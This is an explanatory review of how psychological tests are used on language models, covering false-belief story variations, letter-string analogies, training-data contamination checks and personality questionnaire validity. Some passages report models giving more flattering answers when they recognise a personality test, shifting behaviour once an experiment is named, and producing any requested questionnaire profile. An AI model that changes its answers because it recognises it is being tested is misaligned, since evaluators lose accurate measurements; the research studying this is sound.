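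Kosinski also revised the test so that each of the 40 tasks had eight stories: the original, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. For each story, the model completed one sentence about the facts and another about the character's belief. It had to get all 16 completions right to solve the task. A model that guessed between two words each time would succeed about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts.

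GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% after changes to the stories, and to 20% once Kosinski added the controls. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Ullman's criticism therefore holds for the older model, but ChatGPT-4 can't have relied on copying labels or on assuming that the character is wrong. Kosinski compared ChatGPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, but the comparison is rough because studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

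### People fail some altered items too

Kosinski also objected that a model might fail the stories with transparent containers because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by changing the transparent-container story one step at a time. They concluded that models often miss the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out such implications. But a poor grasp of transparency can't explain why GPT-3-davinci-003 also failed when Sam had filled the bag herself.

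Ullman expected anyone with a theory of mind to find the altered stories easy, but did not try them on people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tried them on 757 participants. GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Some of the stories may be confusing. For example, the story with the question about Mark includes a statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which might suggest that somebody moved the cat again.

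A lower score on altered items can therefore mean that the model relied on the surface form of the originals, or that the new items are harder for everyone. To tell these apart, researchers need to give both versions to people and compare

(model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score).

Suppose that a model's accuracy falls from 95% on the original items to 60% on the altered ones. If people score 95% on both, the model's drop is 35 percentage points larger than theirs, and the model probably depended on something in the original wording that people don't need. If people also fall from 95% to 60%, the experiment gives no reason to think that the model solves the task in a different way. Even a large difference between the drops doesn't show which step the model got wrong. Pi and colleagues needed a series of smaller alterations to find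 that out.

People's answers can also shift when a change in wording leaves the correct answer the same. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that people were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". A likely reason is that we often say "thinks" when we suspect that someone is wrong. Language models showed the same bias, and the human effect was close to the middle of the models' range.

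Adding containers also makes a difference. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in one of four containers, and her sister moves it to another and rearranges them all. People gave a probability of 59–71% that Alice would look in the original container. GPT-5 predicted that they would give 80–85%. About half of its reasoning traces included references to research in which 80–90% of people choose the original container, but such studies typically use only two containers. Knowledge of this research led GPT-5 to overestimate the probability people would give in a version that the research didn't cover.

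### Faux pas, and what counts as theory of mind

Changing a test item can also reveal an ability that the original item missed. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B on false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas and stories involving, for example, lies and misunderstandings. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published items during training. However, Strachan and colleagues had also written new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on those.

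In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Test-takers are asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the official answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified the remark as hurtful, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Perhaps it couldn't infer that Lisa didn't know, treated both possibilities as equally likely, or made the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every such question correctly, which rules out an inability to make the inference.

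Llama-2 scored well on faux pas only because it kept answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4's cautious answer was arguably more accurate, since the reader is never told what Lisa knew, but it counted as a failure under the scoring rules.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they haven't settled whether a model has to match people's behaviour or the computations that produce it. They add that many tests also measure abilities other than theory of mind, as the transparent-bag item does.

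If we judge theory of mind by behaviour alone, GPT-4's results on most of Strachan and colleagues' tests are good evidence that it has it. Kosinski leans towards this view, noting that Alan Turing saw no practical difference between having a mental ability and behaving as if one had it. Ullman had already argued against it in 2023, on the grounds that we judge minds partly by how behaviour comes about. For example, we don't need to thank a recorded message for wishing us a nice day. On Ullman's view, passing false-belief tests can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but weak evidence in a model.

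Altered items can't settle this disagreement, because each one excludes only the shortcuts its author thought of. Evidence about a model's computations has to come from inside the model. For example, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that some components of Qwen2.5-14B that respond to false beliefs respond similarly to out-of-date photographs.

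Ullman also worried that publishing a full set of alterations would let developers train models on them. A model could then pass the tests by learning more and more special cases, and researchers would still not know whether it reasons about beliefs.

### Newer models

Leading models now make fewer errors when test items are altered in this way. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new task for each of Ullman's principles, because newer models might have trained on the published versions. They gave the tasks to reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, and ran Claude with reasoning on and off. The reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to changes in the prompt and the story. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the correct solution more reliably, and they see little sign of a fundamentally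 new way of reasoning about minds. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

Trott and colleagues studied how much models can learn about beliefs from the statistics of language. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each. For each version, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the object's two locations as the next word, so the model couldn't reason in writing first. The character watches the object move in half of the versions, so a model that always chose the original location would score 50%.

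The 41 models in the main sample, all with public weights, averaged 56.4%. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5%, while people averaged 82.7%. A model with ten times as many parameters tended to score about 8 percentage points higher.

Language statistics could therefore explain the human reaction to the word "thinks", but the models learned only part of the human sensitivity to what a character has seen. This doesn't show that no language model can learn the rest, because the largest models that Trott and colleagues tested had about 70 billion parameters, and none of the 41 had the chance to work through the story before answering.

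Most false-belief stories test what a character believes at a single moment. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, used conversations in which someone changes their mind. For example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. They asked multiple-choice questions about what the characters believed before and after the change. Six models averaged 63.9% on the later belief but only 27.7% on the earlier one, where guessing would give 25%.

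Llama 3.1-8B got 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs right, which is well below chance. It must have chosen some wrong answers more often than chance, most likely the newer belief, which is among the options in the researchers' example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias, the tendency of recent information to outweigh older information in people's judgements. But they didn't give the questions to people, so the size of the effect in people on this test is unknown. The models were also small or already dated, and the strongest of them, Llama 3.3-70B, got 40.9% of the same questions right.

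Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, changed the task from answering questions to taking actions. The model receives a goal, such as making Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard. It can let her see the clock there, send her out of the room, and then move the clock. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. For every goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs come about, with questions for the model to answer. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

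| Model | Answered all questions correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on the questions, but GPT-5 was more than twice as successful at bringing the beliefs about. In 74 cases, GPT-5 achieved the goal and then got at least one question about the matching story wrong. Performance on the questions is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can plan around beliefs.

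GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop display instead of text. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues report that GPT-5's performance varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding. On the false-belief tasks, its success rate in each setting typically differed from its average by about four percentage points, compared with about two for people. With only 88 such tasks per setting, chance could produce a difference of that size.

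*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which players have to anticipate an opponent. "Mentalization" here means working out others' beliefs and intentions and using them to choose one's own actions. The researchers compared 2,099 model runs with 251 people on two games. In the first, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while a programmed employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 hardly ever chose to work, and its average payoff was 18.5. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing, its payoff rose to 27.8, close to the human level.

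This may be evidence that the prompt made GPT-4.1 think about its opponent, and its predictions were better than chance. But the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. Some of the benefit may have come from less repetitive play, since groups that switched between options more often tended to earn more.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of varying sophistication. The simplest doesn't model the player's thinking, while the most sophisticated accounts for the player trying to predict it. GPT-5 beat the human average against every program, and did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, whereas people had three seconds per choice and had to remember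 earlier rounds. Not having to rely on memory may explain part of GPT-5's advantage.

### Letter-string analogies

A similar dispute arose over analogies. In one type of problem, abcd becomes abce, and the task is to change ijkl in the same way. The answer is ijkm, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 problems like this, along with number patterns, word analogies and stories. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of them without seeing solved examples first. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training.

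New letter strings are easy to write, but they all use a sequence that appears countless times in training data. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore altered the alphabet itself. Suppose that the prompt gives the following alphabet, in which f and m have changed places:

a b c d e m g h i j k l f n o p q r s t u v w x y z

If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become now? The letter after d is still e, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. In this alphabet, the letter after l is f, so the answer is ijkf. Someone who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer ijkm, so that answer shows where the reasoning went wrong.

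Lewis and Mitchell also gave their problems to people, which makes their evidence stronger than Ullman's. They first reported results in 2024 and extended them in *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed high when the alphabet was altered, but GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The difference was smaller on more complex problems because both people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

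Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the altered problems require counting through an unfamiliar sequence, which language models were known to do badly, and that this skill is separate from seeing the analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to keep track of the letters, it did about as well as people.

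The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, and that its failure to apply the rule to a strange alphabet doesn't show that it couldn't. But the reply doesn't restore the original comparison with people, because they solved the problems without running code. Reasoning models can write out an alphabet and step through it before they answer, so difficulty with counting should affect them less than it affected GPT-4.

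But counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In one of the original tests, the solver reads a story and picks which of two other stories is analogous to it. Lewis and Mitchell swapped the order of the two options, which makes the problem no harder and requires no counting. The order affected the GPT models' choices but not people's.

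## Checks for memorised test material

Altered items can show that a model depends on the familiar wording of a question, as the false-belief stories and letter strings did. They don't establish whether the question was in the model's training data, or what else the model learned about the test. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a researcher enters only "Jerica is" and the model completes the sentence exactly, the model has very probably memorised the question.

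A model can also learn an item's correct or typical answer, the scoring rule, and published findings about how people or earlier models responded. This knowledge affects ability tests and questionnaires differently.

A model that has seen the questions on an ability test but not the answers gains little advantage, because it still has to work the answers out. On a personality questionnaire, though, familiar wording may help the model recognise the test, and models tend to give more flattering answers when they do.

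Memorised correct answers raise an ability score directly. Questionnaires have no correct answers, but papers report the average ratings from many samples of people. A model that reproduces those averages will look like a typical person, however it behaves outside the questionnaire.

Knowing the scoring rule can help a model on an ability test when the official answer is debatable. In the curtain story, for example, a model could say that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new because that answer earns the point. On a questionnaire, a model that knows which items are reverse-keyed can produce any profile it is asked for, and can do so consistently, so the scores would pass a reliability check.

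Published findings can raise or lower a model's ability score. A model may make a classic mistake because its training text describes people making it, or avoid the mistake because the text explains it. If a researcher asks the model to fill in a questionnaire as a 70-year-old, its answers may reflect studies of how personality changes with age.

### An audit of four questionnaires

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Han, Song and colleagues tested 21 models for memorised wording and scoring rules. They used four inventories: the BFI-44 (the Big Five personality traits), the PVQ-40 (ten values, such as security and achievement), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (five moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty) and the Short Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They ran five tasks, three times each, at a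 temperature of 0.7.

In the first task, the model received the name of an inventory and the number of an item, and had to write out the item. Another program turned the model's text and the real item into vectors a and b, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers then computed

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As a baseline, Han and colleagues compared each item with a short description of the trait it measures, which gave an average similarity of 0.32.

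For the second task, the researchers hid the most informative word in each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The score is the proportion of items for which the model recovered the word. The task has no obvious chance level, because nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the inventory would guess the word. As a baseline, they used the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores, which ranged from 0.16 on the BFI-44 to 0.41 on the PVQ-40.

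The third task was to match each item to its trait. Precision is the share of items the model assigned to a trait that really belong there, and recall is the share of that trait's items it found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers averaged F1 over the traits. Random guessing among D traits gives about 1/D, or 0.20 for the Big Five.

Next, the model had to state how many points each answer option earns, including on reverse-keyed items. With N items and R options per item, the error is

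error = (1 / NR) × Σ |official score − model's score|

If a model assigns scores at random on a scale with K points, its expected error is (K² − 1)/(3K), which is 1.60 for a five-point scale.

Finally, the researchers named a target score and asked the model to choose the answer that would produce it. The error is the average distance between the target and the score achieved:

error = (1 / N) × Σ |target − score achieved|

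They used the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets. On a five-point scale, a random answer is equally likely to score 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the expected errors are:

- target 1: (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2
- target 3: (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2
- target 5: (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 2

The average of 2, 1.2 and 2 is about 1.73. The same calculation gives 2.17 for a six-point scale.

| Task | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
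|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the item (similarity) | 0.32, from a trait description | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Supply the hidden word (success rate) | 0.16 to 0.41, from the weakest models | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Match the item to its trait (F1) | 0.20, with five traits | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Score the answer options (error) | 1.60, on a five-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Produce a requested score (error) | 1.73, on a five-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

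Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories such as the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 are strongly contaminated. The other two inventories showed weaker signs of contamination, perhaps because fewer papers discuss them.

### Memory or comprehension?

The evidence of memorised wording is strong for GPT-5 but weak for the average model. An average similarity of 0.31 is no higher than a general description of the trait would score. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models averaged 0.17, against a baseline of 0.30. The researchers also left out refusals, which probably raised the averages if models tended to refuse when they hadn't memorised the item. But a low similarity doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised every item but not their order would also score low.

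A hidden word is easier to guess when the rest of the item hints at it. One PVQ-40 item describes people who want to be rich and have a lot of money, so a reader could easily guess "rich" if it were hidden. This may be why the average success rate was 57% on the PVQ-40 but only 34% on the BFI-44, where many items are only a few words long. GPT-5 recovered 84% of the hidden words on the BFI-44, which would be very hard to do by guessing.

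Matching items to traits may require only language comprehension. Anyone who understands the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a small program that only represents the meaning of sentences to compare items from four personality and values questionnaires with definitions of the traits. The definition closest in meaning was the right one for 77–81% of the items.

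They also rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight language models then judged whether each item measured a given trait. Their F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40 and from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44. The models can't have memorised the new wording, so most of their success must have come from understanding the items. The rewriting deliberately removed clues, so the decline doesn't measure memorisation.

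Producing a requested score is similar. To aim for the maximum extraversion score on the item "I am quiet", the model only has to work out that it should disagree strongly. Han and colleagues' results suggest that memory of the items isn't decisive. On the BFI-44, Qwen3-14B missed the target by 0.03 on average, although it recovered only 21% of the hidden words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 67% of them but missed the target by 0.46.

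Even a model's error in scoring the options can be misleading. Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.25 on the BFI-44, which is worse than chance. A model that reversed every score would have an error of 2.4, so Llama may have understood the scale but listed the scores in the wrong order.

Repeating the tasks with new items about the same traits would give a better baseline. If a model matched new items to traits as well as it matched published ones, there would be no reason to attribute its success to contamination.

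Han and colleagues also didn't measure how contamination affects models' scores when they simply fill in a questionnaire. GPT-5 may have memorised almost all of the BFI-44 and still give the ratings it would have given otherwise. The study showed that some models could manipulate their scores on request, but not whether they do so in ordinary testing.

### Recognising the experiment

A model can use its knowledge of published findings without reciting any part of the test. In one study, groups of models playing a coordination game settled on shared conventions. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may have known from the research literature that players of such games tend to converge, and proposes asking the model whether it recognises the situation. The original researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent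 LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics. They add that their groups also developed collective biases, which knowing that players converge wouldn't obviously explain.

How often a model recognises an experiment depends on what researchers ask it to identify. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that six frontier models, given the instructions from studies that simulate groups of people, correctly inferred the purpose in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot on 39 papers, older models did so in 50.8% of cases. A capable reader can often work out an experiment's purpose from clear instructions, so the increase may reflect better comprehension as well as more knowledge of the literature.

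Wu and colleagues set a harder task in their collection of cognitive experiments, asking models for the exact title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named 29 of 175 papers (16.6%) and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. For the three models that did best, the correlation between how accurately a model recalled the title and how closely its answers matched people's was only about 0.1 and not statistically significant. A small effect is still possible, and a model may have learned a paper's results but not its title.

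Models often seem to know a study's general finding without the numbers. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), several models could name the paper behind a market experiment and describe its main result, that traders' forecasts can produce price bubbles. But they usually guessed a peak price of 100–300, when the real peak was near 1,000. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. It reported recalling 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the original. A model that shows an effect in the same direction as people may therefore be following a finding it partly remembers. A close match in the size of the effect is harder to explain this way.

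Unpublished studies are a better test for memorisation. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy stayed high for studies that were still unpublished. GPT-4 can't have been repeating those studies' results, though it may have learned from similar studies.

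Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether identifying an experiment changes a model's behaviour. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people working for the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about which line matches another, and then the participant answers. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose replaced the group with scripted messages and varied whether the system prompt named the experiment.

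The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it. The rate was 39.2% when the task used strings of invented symbols instead of lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any of these conditions.

This is good evidence that naming an experiment can produce the published result in a model that otherwise wouldn't show it. The model may have been recalling Asch's findings, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name for an experiment to see whether its behaviour follows the name or the task.

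Writing a new scenario may not stop a model from using what it knows about a published experiment. In framing experiments, people tend to prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. When Bose didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect. When Bose named it, the model's preference for the safe option was 62 percentage points stronger for gains than for losses in the textbook scenario, and 79 points stronger in an invented one. Memory of the textbook wording can't explain the larger effect in the invented scenario, but the model may have known what a framing experiment is supposed to find. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not generalise.

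### How much exposure changes a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to train models that differ only in how many copies of the test their training data contains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero.

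The models had clearly memorised text without learning mathematics. But the largest had only 344 million parameters and couldn't solve the problems without contamination, so a frontier model might learn something more general from the same material.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. This would probably not solve the problem for questionnaires, because an answer is often a single number. In a long memorised solution, one wrong token can disrupt everything that follows.

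Researchers who can't train their own models can check for memorisation by comparing a model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a general benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the questions referred to key people or things indirectly. GPT-4o improved from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, but it had written them, which may have made them easier for it. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the change in any one model.

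They also hid a word and one of the wrong answer options in each of 513 questions. On average, the models reconstructed enough of one or the other to count as contaminated on 72.5% of the questions. This test has the same weakness as Han and colleagues' hidden-word task. Its chance level for the hidden word assumes a random choice from the whole vocabulary, but the rest of the sentence often makes the word easy to guess.

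Most of this work tries to detect contamination. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what a model would have scored without it. The developer deliberately puts some test items into the training data and keeps others out. Since the developer knows which are which, it can use them to calibrate an estimate of the probability p that the model has seen any other item. Another model helps to estimate q, the probability that the tested model would have answered correctly without having seen the item. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for the item is

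p × q + (1 − p) × y

Suppose a model answers an item correctly. If the probability that it has seen the item is p = 0.8, and its chance of answering correctly without having seen it is q = 0.5, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models, one deliberately contaminated and the other not. When a random 30% of MMLU items were heavily contaminated, the uncorrected score was typically off by 13.1 percentage points and the corrected score by 1.8. When the contaminated items were the hardest ones, the correction reduced the error only from 29.2 to 15.4 points. About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate p, but estimating q required several hundred.

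The method needs the developer's cooperation, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies of items from general benchmarks. To apply it to a questionnaire, researchers would also need to replace q with how the model would have rated itself if it had never seen the item. Another model's answers can indicate how hard a mathematics question is, but they are a poor guide to the tested model's personality.

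### Remedies and their costs

Rewording the items is the easiest remedy, but it can change what a test measures. Song and colleagues compared how models ranked the traits on the original and rewritten items. The average correlation was 0.72 for values and 0.65 for personality. For comparison, the correlation between the full test and its short version was 0.74 for values (the PVQ-40 and its official short version) and 0.77 for personality (the BFI-44 and its short version). Rewording therefore changed the values profile about as much as switching to the short version would, and the personality profile somewhat more. These correlations don't show whether the models had been relying on memorised items, on obvious clues, or on details that differ between the original and rewritten items.

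Translation can also make verbatim recall less likely. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on Lithuanian questionnaires. The highest rate of close recall was 4.7%, and 22 models showed none. Recall was unrelated to how well the models imitated survey respondents (a correlation of −0.04). The study couldn't rule out that the models knew the English versions, which would be enough to reveal the traits being measured and the scoring rules.

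Entirely new items remove more of the familiar material, but they take more work to develop. Song and colleagues used a set based on 104 real requests for advice or conversation, with five possible replies to each. Its developers needed ratings from 681 people to establish which values and traits the replies expressed. They linked a reply to a trait only if people who scored higher on the trait tended to find the reply more like their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30. Once developers publish such a set, its items can enter the training data of later models.

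A program can generate new problems for every test, as Binz and Schulz did with their gambles. This suits tasks whose answers follow from a rule but is less suited to self-descriptions, because there are only so many ways to ask whether someone is talkative before the items start to measure something else. Developers can still train models on the same kind of problem, and new content can change the difficulty. When Bose replaced Asch's lines with invented symbols, the Llama models made errors on up to 10% of trials even without a group giving wrong answers.

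Researchers can keep their items private instead. Other researchers then can't check the wording or repeat the study unless they get restricted access. The items also don't stay fully private if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there. A group comparing models over several years would need a large supply of items so that it could replace any that leak.

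Whichever remedy researchers choose, evidence for the original test doesn't automatically apply to the new version. They need to give both versions to the same people, check that the new items are reliable and still measure the intended traits, and collect new human averages for comparison. For example, when ChatGPT-4 rewrote emotional intelligence tests, people's scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of only 0.46. If both versions had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation without random error would be 0.46 / 0.70, or about 0.66, so they would still measure partly different things.

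Researchers also need to check the new version on models. On an ability test, they can compare how much models' and people's scores drop, as with the altered false-belief stories. A difference between versions of a questionnaire is harder to interpret, because questionnaires have no correct answers that would show which profile is more accurate.

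## Personality and values questionnaires: are the answers consistent, and do they measure traits?

A personality questionnaire has no correct answers, so researchers have to judge the answers by how well they fit together. A test taker who agrees with "is talkative", for example, should disagree with "tends to be quiet".

Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The BFI-44 measures them with 44 short descriptions, which the test taker rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Scorers flip the rating on a reverse-keyed item by subtracting it from 6.

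A model that answers 4 to both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" gets the same middling extraversion score as one that answers 3 to both, but the raw ratings reveal the difference. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a pair of formulas to separate the trait from the habit of answering high or low. If F is the average rating on ordinary items and R is the average on reverse-keyed items before flipping, then on a five-point scale

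trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

| "Is talkative" | "Tends to be quiet" | Extraversion | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Its effect on the score depends on the share of items that are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score. On a 1-to-5 scale, a model that always answers 4 scores 3 if half of the items are reverse-keyed, 3.5 if a quarter are, and 4 if none are.

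The PVQ-40, which measures values, has no reverse-keyed items, so researchers usually subtract the test taker's average rating across all items from the score for each value. The adjusted scores reflect the relative priority of each value, so a model doesn't score higher by rating everything highly.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Its measure of acquiescence, which is twice the response bias above, averages close to zero in people but was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. About one person in nine scored higher than GPT-4, so GPT-4's score alone wouldn't be very unusual for a human.

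### The case for the questionnaires

Language models learn from text that is full of people's values, attitudes and habits. Pellert and colleagues argue that a model inevitably picks up something like a psychological profile from this text, though they stress that they are speaking metaphorically. If so, an inventory could reveal an undesirable slant before a company uses the model to screen job applications.

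Six English-language models of a type that predates ChatGPT had surprisingly similar profiles on the BFI-44. All six scored high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. Most also scored fairly low on measures of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, though two scored high on narcissism.

Such a profile is useful only if the scores are reliable and measure the traits they are named after. Checking this takes many test takers, because the usual statistics depend on how scores vary between them. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) therefore had each of 18 models answer in the role of many different people. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 combinations. The biographies contained everyday details, such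 as a job in an animal shelter or an allergy to peanuts.

Each profile answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and 11 shorter tests. The researchers presented every item separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They then checked whether profiles' scores for the same trait correlated between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44 (convergent validity), and whether these correlations were on average at least 0.40 higher than those between different traits (discriminant validity).

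| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Correlation for the same trait | Difference from other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The last column matters because a prompt that simply raised every rating could make two inventories agree, but it would also tend to make different traits look related.

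The better models' scores also correlated with scores on the other tests much as people's do. Higher agreeableness went with less reported aggression, and higher extraversion with more reported positive emotion. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement (0.74) and conformity (0.73). However, these other tests were also questionnaires, so the results show only that self-reports agree with one another. The next section covers whether they agree with behaviour.

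Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones usually did better. Llama 2 models without that training had correlations of about zero between the two inventories at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities a model needs for following instructions and understanding language also let it portray a personality. To answer consistently, a model has to keep track of the biography, recognise that differently worded items concern the same trait, and use the scale the right way round. A model that only continues text may do none of these. The researchers note that the same models had improved in the same order on tests of reading comprehension and reasoning.

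The researchers could also change the scores with prompts that described characters using adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent", at nine levels of intensity. For 11 of 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. *MindShift* (2025) reports a similar result for the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless answering. The scores of large instruction-trained models moved in the requested direction at least 95% of the time, and the checks identified models whose answers were too inconsistent to use.

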